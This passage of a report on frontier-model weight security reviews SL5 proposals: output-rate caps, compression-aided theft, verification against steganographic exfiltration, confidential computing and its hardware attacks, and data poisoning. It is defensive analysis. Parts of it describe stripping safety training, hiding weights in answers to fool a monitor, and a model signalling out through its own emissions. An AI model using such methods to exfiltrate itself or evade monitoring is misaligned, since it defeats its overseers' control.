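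Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that all other protective measures are worthless if a terrorist or hostile state can steal the model, because a thief is free of the maker's restrictions. Ladish and his colleagues tested how easily such restrictions can be removed, using Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They removed its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be the most careful with it.

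Open-weight models weaken this argument too. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, anyone can strip its safeguards in the same way, so SL5 will have delayed the danger by four months. Defenders could use that time, for example to fix software flaws that the new model can find. But the delay would have to be much longer to justify SL5 on these grounds alone, which could happen if open-weight developers held back the models with the most dangerous abilities.

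SL5 protects most when a company keeps its best model for internal research. Outsiders can't distil a model without access to its outputs, and no published model may match it for some time. The SL5 Task Force has this case in mind, but it is also the case in which the company's own researchers would have to work under the restrictions every day.

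## Whether a model can be used while its weights stay isolated

A company can make a model's weights very safe by disconnecting them from everything, but then the model can't earn money or help with research. Both require exchanging data with people or other systems, and any connection that carries the model's answers out might also carry out its weights. Whether a company can keep the weights safe and still use the model depends on how much data has to leave, compared with the size of the weights, and on who receives it.

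### Four uses and what each one sends out

Training takes in enormous amounts of data but sends out very little. Engineers mostly need progress figures and error messages, and the weights can stay where training produced them. An air gap therefore suits training if it all happens at one site.

Research on the weights themselves, such as fine-tuning or interpretability, is similar. A detailed recording of a model's internal activity can be larger than the model, but researchers can analyse it inside the weight enclave and take out only the results.

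Internal use is harder, because employees and AI agents need a steady stream of answers. But those answers stay within the company. In the draft standard, they pass from the enclave into the wider SL5 Network, which also has no outside connection, so a thief who got the weights out of the enclave would still face a second barrier. A public service sends its answers directly to outsiders at all hours, and some of them may be working with the thief.

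| Use | What has to leave the enclave | Who receives it | Can it live behind an air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Progress figures, error messages | Engineers on the isolated network | Yes, at a single site |
| Research on the weights | Test scores, summaries | Researchers on the isolated network | Yes |
| Internal use | Answers, code, plans | Staff and AI agents on the isolated network | Yes, if the volume stays low |
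| Public service | Every answer to every customer | Anyone | No |

RAND expects a company to put all production use, including its own internal use, into sealed modules that nobody had built as of 2024. Thiergart and colleagues instead keep internal use inside the air-gapped network, so a company that followed their plan could use its best model internally at SL5 without waiting for the modules.

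### How an output-rate limit works

To set an output-rate limit, a company estimates how many bytes a thief would need and decides how long a theft must take for the model to be worth little by the end. Dividing the bytes by the time gives the highest safe rate. Engineers then build a connection that physically can't carry data any faster, for instance with the low-bandwidth cables that RAND suggests, because an attacker who took over the computers could lift a limit set in software. Incoming data needs no cap, since only outgoing data can contain the weights.

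Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. If data can leave at one megabyte per second, copying them all out would take 23 days. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take a little over six years. A company that wanted a theft to take at least two years could limit outbound data to about 32 kilobytes per second.

A line that carries ten kilobytes per second can transmit 2,500 tokens per second, at four bytes per token. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an average user gets ten pages of 500 words a day from a model. That is about 27 kilobytes, so the line could serve some 32,000 people if they spread their requests evenly over the day. Most AI laboratories could serve their entire staff at this rate.

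AI agents would use up the allowance much faster. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second continuously sends 200 bytes per second, so 50 of them would use the line's full capacity. A laboratory with thousands of automated researchers would have to keep most of their text inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

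A large public service can't stay under such a cap. A service that produces a million tokens per second, enough for about 13 million users at ten pages a day, sends out four megabytes of legitimate text per second. A cap below that rate would cut off customers, and a cap above it would give almost no protection, because four megabytes per second is enough to copy out the whole two-terabyte model in under six days. Images, speech and video make the problem worse because they take far more data than text.

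Dividing the customers among many copies of the model, each with its own cap, doesn't solve this. RAND's SL4 limit applies to each protected installation, and its example is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is about three kilobytes per second, so the million-token service would need roughly 1,260 installations. Even if every cap held, the installations together could send out the whole model in under six days. The company therefore has to limit the combined output of all the copies.

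A company can avoid the conflict between isolating a model's weights and selling access to it by keeping its best model internal and selling a weaker one. This works if the best model's value for research justifies its cost. It is a poor option for a company that needs sales of its best model to pay for its data centres.

### What compression does to the sums

A thief may not need the full two terabytes. Developers often store 16 bits per weight, but RAND advises defenders to assume that four are enough, since models still perform decently at that precision. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities.

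Brown and colleagues argue that thieves could compress a model much further than companies do. Companies need the compressed model to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a copy that needs expensive repair before it works. The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training it on a billion more tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

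The next table shows how long two terabytes of 16-bit weights would take to leave at different degrees of compression.

| Size the thief needs | At 4 MB per second (public service) | At 1 MB per second | At 10 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (uncompressed) | 5.8 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 500 GB (4 bits per weight) | 35 hours | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |
| 143 GB (14-fold) | 10 hours | 40 hours | 5.4 months |
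| 12.5 GB (160-fold) | 52 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues infer from Llama-3-70B that 160-fold compression may be possible, because the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not report how well the compressed model works. On Qwen2-7B, the larger of their two main test models, compression to about 1.5 bits per weight gave an MMLU score of 48.5, compared with 34.0 for an existing method and 25 for guessing. They repaired that model with only a twentieth as much training data, so the two results are hard to compare. Nobody outside the companies can easily test whether a frontier model would remain usable after the same treatment.

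Compression also gives the defender less time to notice a theft. In Brown and colleagues' model of an attack, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the theft's length in days. If p is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 6.3 years has almost no chance of success. Compression by a factor of 14 shortens the theft to 165 days and raises the chance to 19 per cent, and compression by a factor of 160 raises it to about 86 per cent.

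A company can offset compression by lowering the cap. If the weights were compressed 14-fold, the cap would have to fall to about 700 bytes per second for a copy to take six years again. That is still enough for some 2,300 people at ten pages a day each, but for only three or four agents writing continuously. Employees could therefore keep using the model under the lower cap, but internal use by large numbers of agents would have to move almost entirely into the enclave.

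Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or to find, and a hidden watermark that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. They prefer the watermark because it takes few resources and is fairly robust. It would help investigators after a theft but would not slow the theft.

### Why experts disagreed about rate limits

RAND describes its experts' discussion of rate limits as a "heated debate". Supporters expected the limits to have little effect on legitimate work. Critics thought the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND does not record which kind of use each side had in mind, but either prediction about legitimate work could be right depending on the use, because a cap would barely affect researchers who need test scores but would shut down a popular chatbot.

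The objection that output caps don't work is harder to dismiss, because their effectiveness depends on how small the weights can get. RAND warns that rate limits may stop being practical if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. Thiergart and colleagues likewise require other controls if the weights are not much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

Some of RAND's examples show how easily a company could set a limit too high. For SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code next to the weights, as long as total output per year stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte per month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, the percentage limit allows 10 gigabytes a year, but the quotas together allow 600. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take out the whole model,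 but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 50 gigabytes a month, as much as RAND allows from an isolated network at SL5.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease this conflict. An interface for running the model could accept only text and return only tokens. A fine-tuning interface could offer two fixed operations, running data forward through the model and passing the correction signals back. Many people could then work with a model without being able to read its weights, although the security team would have to check that nobody could reconstruct the weights by making many permitted requests.

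### Checking answers for hidden data

If a company can't reduce the volume of public answers, it can try to make sure that they carry no hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The paper assumes that the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and uses steganography, hiding pieces of the weights in normal-looking replies to an outside accomplice.

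The defence relies on a model's answers being almost reproducible. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second run with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. Small differences remain because chips round numbers differently when they calculate in a different order. In the experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens could vary in this way. To escape notice, hidden data has to fit into that variation.

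In this check, a separate server that passes messages to and from customers records every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them to estimate how likely each recorded token would be if the model had run correctly. If the recorded answers differ too much from what the trusted copy would produce, the security team investigates.

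Checking answers takes much less computation than generating them. The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass instead of producing them one at a time. It also needs to check only a sample of the messages. If one message in a hundred carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would include at least one such message with 99 per cent probability.

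Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

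For the two-terabyte model behind the million-token service, a 200-fold slowdown increases the time needed to steal the weights from 5.8 days to a little over three years. This is about as effective as a strict output-rate limit, and customers still get all their answers. But the time depends on how many bits the thief has to move, so compressing the weights shortens it. A copy compressed 14-fold would take about 83 days to steal, and one compressed 160-fold would take about a week.

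The rate of false alarms is unclear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 10⁻² in their abstract and as 10⁻² per cent in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens and the company checks every token, a million tokens per second would set off 10,000 false alarms per second at the higher rate and 100 at the lower. The company would have to combine evidence from many messages before anyone investigated, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how best to do this.

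The method rests on several assumptions:

- the attacker can't send data out through side channels or any other route;
- the verification server runs honest code;
- the log is complete, and nobody can alter it;
- the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check;
- the attacker can't influence the seeds.

On the last assumption, the main text allows outside users to choose seeds, but an appendix rules this out and warns that the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can manipulate the randomness. A company that wanted the full protection would have to follow the appendix and generate the seeds itself.

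An OC5 team would try to break these assumptions. If it could take over the servers that answer customers, it might also take over the server that checks them. Rinberg and colleagues note that the verification server is easier to defend, because it can run slow, simple code and needs to send out little more than a verdict. A company could run several such servers, each managed by a different team. Each would hold another copy of the weights, but with a far stricter output cap than any public service could work with.

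The method detects hidden data but does not by itself stop it. A company could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but it would then have to check every answer and make customers wait. Rinberg and colleagues measured ordinary conversations and did not determine how much more an attacker could hide by choosing prompts carefully. They also did not test the common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept, and some versions of it would leave more room for hidden data. They seem to have achieved their main aims, which were to help companies move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay a basis for SL5.

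Cryptography offers a stronger check in principle. With a zero-knowledge proof, a server can prove that it ran the right model correctly without anyone repeating the calculation. According to Rinberg and colleagues, producing such a proof for models the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, which is too slow for a public service.

### A device that runs a model but can't release it

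Output-rate limits and verification are meant to slow or detect theft if an attacker reaches the weights. The sealed module that RAND proposes for production would prevent the theft instead, because it should never have any way to output the weights. The volume of answers would then matter much less.

The idea goes further than ordinary confidential computing. At SL4, RAND wants the key that decrypts the weights to exist only inside protected hardware, but the encrypted weights can be stored elsewhere. At SL5, the weights themselves may exist only inside the module, so a thief could not steal an encrypted copy now and decrypt it years later if the encryption failed.

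RAND wants the hardware itself to enforce limits on what the module can do, because an attacker might obtain the key that signs approved code. A tamper-proof case would protect the module against physical attack. RAND cites "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices, as the standard for the case, but FIPS 140-3 has only four levels. RAND also advises asking national security agencies for guidance, which is probably more useful.

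With such modules, a company could in principle offer its best model to the public, or even run it on a customer's premises, without trusting the building's operators. The company would still need separate defences against distillation.

The module does not fit easily with the rest of RAND's benchmark because it has to sit inside an SL4 environment, which has its own output cap. At RAND's example cap of 5 per cent a year, a two-terabyte model could serve only about 10,000 people at ten pages a day. RAND says the threshold needs more research. A company with a working module could argue for a much higher cap, but then one fewer independent layer would protect the weights if the module failed.

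Scaling up is probably the hardest of the design problems that RAND left open. To meet rising demand, the company would have to copy the weights into more modules. The device is designed to prevent copying, so it needs a secure way to make these copies.

### Training across several sites

A cap that is harmless for a model in internal use can make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In the usual method, each site processes different data and calculates a correction for every weight. The sites then combine their corrections before the next step. Without compression, one set of corrections is about as large as the weights.

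If a step takes 20 seconds and the corrections take up two terabytes, the connection would have to carry about 100 gigabytes per second. Under a cap of ten kilobytes per second, a single exchange would take more than six years. On a connection fast enough for training, a thief could copy the weights in 20 seconds. Better compression would have to shrink the corrections about ten-million-fold to fit under the cap.

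Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to a single facility, so exchanges of this size would have to go by courier. A two-terabyte disk is small and cheap, but the delivery time is an obstacle. With one delivery a day, the sites in this example would each take 4,320 steps before they could combine their work.

Low-communication training methods fit the rule better, because they let sites work separately for many steps between exchanges. With an exchange every 500 steps, couriers would have to travel between sites about every three hours. They could conceivably do this between neighbouring buildings, but not across a continent. Distant sites would need a method that can run for several thousand steps between exchanges without producing a noticeably worse model.

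Reinforcement learning may be more suitable because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which the sites can run separately before combining the results. The daily courier exchange that Thiergart and colleagues suggest is meant for this kind of training. A laboratory could do the initial training at its largest site, carry a copy of the weights to each of the others, and then use all the sites for reinforcement learning.

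Even one two-terabyte disk a day would break RAND's rules, because it comes to about 60 terabytes a month, 1,200 times the 50 gigabytes that RAND allows out of an isolated network. RAND exempts only weights inside a sealed module, so the courier would have to carry one instead of a disk. Guards and approvers might also stop examining the deliveries closely once they became routine.

The single-facility rule is much less of a problem for running a finished model than for training one. Each site needs only one delivery of weights per version, and its enclave can then work alone. A laboratory could spread its internal use over many data centres, but it would need enough electricity and accelerators in one place for its largest training run. Otherwise, it would have to train more slowly or build a smaller model.

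## Whether chips, suppliers and outside data can be trusted

A weight enclave can prevent a model's weights from leaving only if the equipment inside works as its makers describe. A laboratory buys accelerators that few people outside the manufacturer understand in detail, and it trains its models on data that strangers wrote. If an attacker has altered the accelerators or the data, the laboratory brings the attack inside when it installs the hardware or loads the data.

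### How a chip can use weights that its server can't read

An accelerator sits in a server with an ordinary processor, called the host, which runs the operating system, loads programs and passes data to the accelerator. The host's software is large and likely to contain flaws, so the draft SL5 standard assumes that an attacker may take over the host. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret even if that happens.

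The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator at the factory. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and records what it has loaded. It then uses keys derived from the factory key to sign an attestation, which is a report of its identity and firmware. The owner of the weights checks this report, agrees on an encryption key with the accelerator and sends the encrypted weights through the host, which can't read them.

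The accelerator must then block the host's access to its memory before it decrypts the weights, or the host could copy the decrypted weights. It must also encrypt its answer before restoring that access. A large model runs on many accelerators, so they also have to check each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange.

The weights have to be readable inside the accelerator while it computes, so Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the computing cores and memory as well as for the small part that stores keys. The chip could, for example, erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

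### What NVIDIA sells, and what Rubin changes

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper accelerators and developed it further in the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The table compares them with the draft standard's main requirements.

| Requirement | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | No | Up to 8 accelerators | 72 accelerators in one rack |
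| Isolation that doesn't depend on the host | No | No | No sign of it: the host processors are part of the protected area |
| Resistance to sophisticated physical attack | Excluded | Excluded | Not claimed |
| Defence against harmful combinations of permitted operations | No | No | Not claimed |

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. It begins on the host processor and extends to the accelerators. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that customers need an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with SEV. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks therefore depend on the host. An attacker who breaks the host processor's protection also breaks much of the accelerator's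 protection.

The draft adds that commercial products exclude physical attacks from their scope, which is slightly too broad for NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but include "basic" ones, such as a device that listens in on the connections between chips. The difference is small for SL5, since a state with a billion-dollar budget can afford sophisticated attacks.

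CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's partners were to offer the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment, from the second half of 2026. NVIDIA describes the rack as one security domain of 72 accelerators, 36 host processors and the links between them. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. This is a large step from Blackwell's eight accelerators, because a frontier model may not fit on eight. NVIDIA also makes the host processors, so one company is now responsible for the whole security domain.

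But the host is still inside that area, which was the draft's main objection. NVIDIA also offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option, in which an AI laboratory runs and verifies the machines itself and doesn't have to trust the data centre's owner. This suits a laboratory that rents its computing power, but it helps less if the attacker has already taken over the laboratory's own host software.

Confidential computing no longer slows AI models enough to justify leaving it switched off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test of a 397-billion-parameter model on eight-accelerator Blackwell Ultra hardware. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across 14 settings, with an average of just under 4 per cent. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which only two of the 14 settings reached. The results deserve some caution because NVIDIA was testing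 its own product, but even a 7.5 per cent loss is small compared with what a laboratory would lose through the draft's other restrictions.

Outsiders struggle to check how well the protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt to piece the system together from scattered documents and experiments. Only one component, the software module that connects the accelerator to the operating system, was open source, and the researchers had to infer how some of the others worked. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later study, still calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to NVIDIA. RAND wants formal proof that the components critical to the weights' security work correctly, but a customer can't produce that proof for a design it isn't allowed to see.

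### What TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM showed

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the Intel and AMD features that Blackwell depends on. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device cost under $1,000 and used ordinary electronic parts. The attack exploits the encryption Intel and AMD use, which is deterministic, according to SC Media, meaning the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can learn from the repetitions without breaking the cipher.

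The researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy. An attestation key is more useful to a thief than the contents of one server, because its holder can sign a false report that an unprotected machine is safe. A laboratory that believed such a report would send its weights to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the researchers also used the extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's attestation, so that AI work could run without protection.

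Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out a few weeks earlier. They worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5, and so can be used against Intel's and AMD's latest protections. All three need physical access to a machine.

Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against listening devices on memory connections among NVIDIA's goals, but they leave the host's memory to the processor makers, who don't promise that protection.

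How much this matters for SL5 depends on where the machines are. In a Red Zone, with guards, escorts and at least two people always present, an outsider would find it very hard to attach anything to a server. A technician or supplier would have a better chance. An attacker could also buy a similar server, extract its key and use the key to impersonate a trustworthy machine. The laboratory can block that by accepting attestation only from a list of machines it owns, instead of from any genuine chip. The results are a bigger problem for running a frontier model on a customer's premises without trusting the people there, because the hardware these researchers tested can't support that.

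TEE.fail was published before NVIDIA's Rubin was on sale, so it doesn't show whether Rubin would withstand the attack. NVIDIA says it encrypts Rubin's connections, but that doesn't prove Rubin is safe, because the attack worked on Intel and AMD chips that encrypted theirs too.

### Side channels are a bigger danger to keys than to weights

Someone who records a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions for long enough may be able to work out part of the data it is processing. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to be able to do this with radio emissions. They also say an advanced model might be able to vary its own emissions to send messages out of an isolated building.

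A side channel that leaks 1,000 bits per second would take about 500 years to leak two terabytes of weights, or 36 years if they were compressed 14-fold. It would leak a 256-bit encryption key in a quarter of a second. Even at one bit per second, leaking the key would take just over four minutes. A side channel is therefore most useful to an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights and lacks only the key. This is a good reason for RAND's rule that at SL5 even encrypted weights in use should exist only inside the sealed module.

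Shielding and filtered power supplies weaken such signals before they reach an outside observer. The draft requires racks in weight enclaves to weaken them by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that racks need this much, and leave open how to separate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several secure areas share. Governments have shielded rooms for decades, so these questions affect the cost of a building far more than whether anyone can build it.

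Shielding does not stop an observer who is already inside it. A hostile program on the same machine can measure how long operations take, and a hidden device can monitor the memory. NVIDIA disables its accelerators' performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what the chip is doing. A timeline on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. That entry is weak evidence, but the method resembles that of TEE.fail, a well-documented attack.

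Defenders can measure and reduce a known side channel, but they have no way to list every physical effect that might carry information. RAND's account of the history of stray emissions shows that states can know about such an effect for decades before anyone publishes it.

### Why permitted operations can be dangerous together

An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a block of memory. The host normally decides their order. If the accelerator accepts only signed operations, a hijacked host can't add a new one that steals the weights, but it may be able to misuse the signed ones.

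For example, a model needs one operation that moves numbers between parts of the accelerator's memory and another that sends finished results to the user. Both are harmless in normal use. But if the host makes the accelerator move some of the weights into the results area and then send the results, those weights leave by the approved route. Thiergart and colleagues warn of this composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

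Testing can't rule out every harmful combination of permitted operations. With 50 operations, there are 50¹⁰, or almost 100 quadrillion, possible sequences of ten steps, and running a large model takes far more than ten steps. The draft names two possible remedies.

One approach is to fix the sequence in advance. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the Chinese company Huawei, do this on a Huawei accelerator in *ASCEND-CC*. The model's owner lists the programs in the order they should run and uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic code from the list. Before decrypting the weights, the accelerator blocks the host's access to the accelerator's memory, decrypts the programs the host has loaded and recomputes the code from them. If the host has added, removed or reordered anything, the two codes differ and the accelerator stops.

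The design also removes the need to trust the host processor. The host handles only encrypted data and the keys stay in the accelerator, so an attack like TEE.fail on the host's memory would expose neither weights nor keys. Dhar and colleagues needed to change only firmware and other software, not hardware, and programmers can keep using PyTorch, a common AI toolkit.

The protection cost very little speed in most of their tests:

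| Model | Input length | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 100 tokens | 13.74% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | About 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama-3-ChatQA, 8 billion parameters | About 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |

The extra work is nearly the same however long the computation takes, so it matters less as models and inputs grow. GPT-Neo also took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load, while the larger models showed no measurable difference.

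These figures support the design for a single accelerator. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the chip had 32 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 63 such chips for its weights alone. Dhar and colleagues did not test encrypted links between chips, which a frontier model would use constantly. They also excluded side channels and describe their security analysis as informal. The results show that a host-free design can work, but an American laboratory would still need a supplier of its own to build one.

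The draft also proposes giving the host fewer operations to combine. Programmers can merge many small operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, that runs from start to finish with no opportunity for the host to intervene. If a laboratory allowed only three such programs, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of ten steps, and engineers could realistically analyse them all. They would have to prove that no program leaks data, alone or in combination.

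Thiergart and colleagues like this approach because a laboratory can pursue it without the chip maker's help, though it makes the software harder to write. The laboratory may still need some help, because the restriction holds only if the accelerator rejects all other programs even when an attacker controls the host, and on Blackwell that check depends on the host processor.

Both remedies suit a finished model that answers questions, because it does the same thing millions of times. Research is less regular. Someone who studies a model's internals wants to stop halfway, read out intermediate values and try something new the next day, which a fixed sequence doesn't allow. Thiergart and colleagues designed the enclave for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, but they list it as an open question whether either remedy can work for these tasks.

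### Few suppliers, and chips that nobody can fully inspect

An attacker who can change a chip during manufacture can build in a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The altered chip might still pass attestation, which checks the chip's identity and firmware but not its circuits.

A laboratory can't avoid this risk by switching to accelerators of its own within a few years, and it has few companies to buy from. NVIDIA designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Each of these companies has its own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want contracts to include security requirements at every level of the supply chain, with checks on the vendor's suppliers and the companies that supply them. A laboratory may have little power to insist on this when the supplier has more orders than it can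 fill.

Buying from several suppliers protects secrets better for some equipment than for others. Two encryptors from different suppliers can be used on one line, so the data stays protected if one fails. Accelerators can't back each other up this way, because each one has to compute on unencrypted weights. If a laboratory splits its model between two brands, chips of either brand could leak weights. Using two brands therefore does little for secrecy, though it still protects against a shortage or a factory fire.

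Inspection can also miss altered chips. The draft requires laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned code. For critical hardware, it also requires X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. If an attacker has altered ten accelerators in a delivery of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the laboratory would have to examine about 26,000. Inspectors could still miss the change, because a small alteration to a chip with billions of transistors may look like part of the design.

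If the attacker has altered the design itself, every chip the inspectors sample will contain the backdoor, but they will have no clean chip to compare it with.

The government has a trusted chip manufacturing programme, the Trusted Foundry. According to the draft, private companies can use it only under a government contract, and it would suit only some components. Limits on the output rate are therefore an important second defence, because a backdoor that steals the weights still has to send them out. These limits don't help against a backdoor that sabotages training or shuts the chips down.

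NVIDIA's record suggests how long a laboratory may have to wait for a new security feature. Nertney first described Hopper's confidential computing in July 2023. The version of the white paper that added Blackwell's encrypted links followed in August 2025, and protection for a whole rack was due in the second half of 2026. NVIDIA closed one large gap with each generation. If that continues, a laboratory that wants accelerator-controlled isolation by 2028 or 2029 has perhaps one or two generations left to get it.

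ASCEND-CC suggests a faster route for this feature, because Dhar and colleagues added it to an existing chip through firmware. NVIDIA would have to confirm whether Blackwell or Rubin has suitable circuits. Its accelerators run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so customers can't make the change without NVIDIA. Firmware can't add tamper protection for the computing cores, which has to be built into the physical chip or its package.

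### Training data as a supply

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like outside hardware, as something an attacker can tamper with before it arrives. Poisoned training examples can give a model a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Text that a finished model reads can contain instructions that override its restrictions, and code can include patterns designed to fool an AI reviewer. The draft also warns of a combined attack, in which a state tampers with both a laboratory's software and its training data so that each makes the other more effective.

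Under the draft, software has to screen every kind of data a model might take in, including images, sound, video and configuration files. The laboratory keeps samples of the attacks it finds. It also records which version of the screening software checked each file, so that it can recheck old data when better software is available.

The screening itself is the weak part, and Thiergart and colleagues consider it an unsolved research problem. Ordinary virus scanners look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour, but a poisoned example may be a normal sentence that does harm only in combination with others. A state can also test its examples against the published detectors and use only those that pass.

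Suppose a laboratory collects a billion documents, and a state has poisoned 1,000 of them. The software catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags about a million documents, of which only one in 1,100 is poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work. The laboratory could pay for that review, or it could discard all the flagged documents and lose only 0.1 per cent of its data.

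False alarms are therefore tolerable for bulk training data, and a laboratory can use a strict filter. The 100 poisoned documents that got through in this example are more serious, because in practice nobody would know how many there were or what they did. The 90 per cent detection rate is also generous. Against a state that designs its documents to avoid detection, the true rate might be close to zero, and the laboratory could not measure it.

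A strict filter is less practical for material a laboratory can't replace, such as a software library it depends on or the results of an outside experiment. There are fewer of these, so people can examine them more closely, but an attack designed to look normal is still hard to recognise.

RAND mostly avoided this problem by considering only theft and leaving out measures that need novel research, so a company can plan to complete RAND's list. The draft is also meant to prevent sabotage, so it has to include a defence that doesn't yet exist. It requires laboratories to isolate incoming data and invest in research on detection, but a laboratory could follow all of these instructions and still train a sabotaged model.

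### Which gaps are engineering and which are science

An engineering gap has a demonstrated solution that still has to be built at the right scale. A scientific gap has no known solution, and money and a deadline can't guarantee that anyone will find one. Several of the gaps here are partly engineering and partly scientific.

| Gap | Kind of problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the host out of the trusted parts | Engineering | ASCEND-CC does it on one accelerator |
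| Encrypting links between racks | Engineering | NVIDIA already does it within a rack |
| Resisting physical attack on accelerators | Mostly engineering | Tamper-resistant devices exist, but they are much smaller and nobody can prove that they would stop a state |
| Preventing harmful combinations in a finished model | Engineering | The programs are few and rarely change |
| Preventing them in open-ended research | Partly science | Researchers constantly need new programs |
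| Known side channels | Engineering | Governments already use shielding and filters |
| Unknown side channels | Science | Nobody can test for an effect they haven't thought of |
| Backdoors in finished chips | Partly science | No inspection can examine every circuit in every chip |
| Poisoned data | Science | The best detectors fail against skilled attackers |

Closing the engineering gaps depends heavily on a few chip makers, which also have other customers. Most of those customers want protection from a dishonest cloud operator or a hacker, and current products may be good enough for them. Intel's and AMD's response to TEE.fail suggests that chip makers won't build defences against physical attack unless a large customer or a government asks for them and pays.

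Most of the scientific gaps matter more for sabotage than for theft. A laboratory that can't be sure of its chips can still keep them in a guarded building and limit how fast data leaves it. If the outbound connection is slow enough, even a thief with a backdoor in every accelerator would need years to extract the weights. There is no similar fallback for poisoned data, because it does its damage without anything having to leave the building.

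## Whether AI progress helps defenders or attackers more

RAND defines SL5 by the best attackers of the day, so a system that could plausibly stop them in 2026 may fail against the same attackers in 2029. AI will probably help attackers improve faster, because they can use the models a laboratory wants to protect to search for flaws in its software and encryption. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair those flaws first.

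### How AI could shrink a state's stock of flaws

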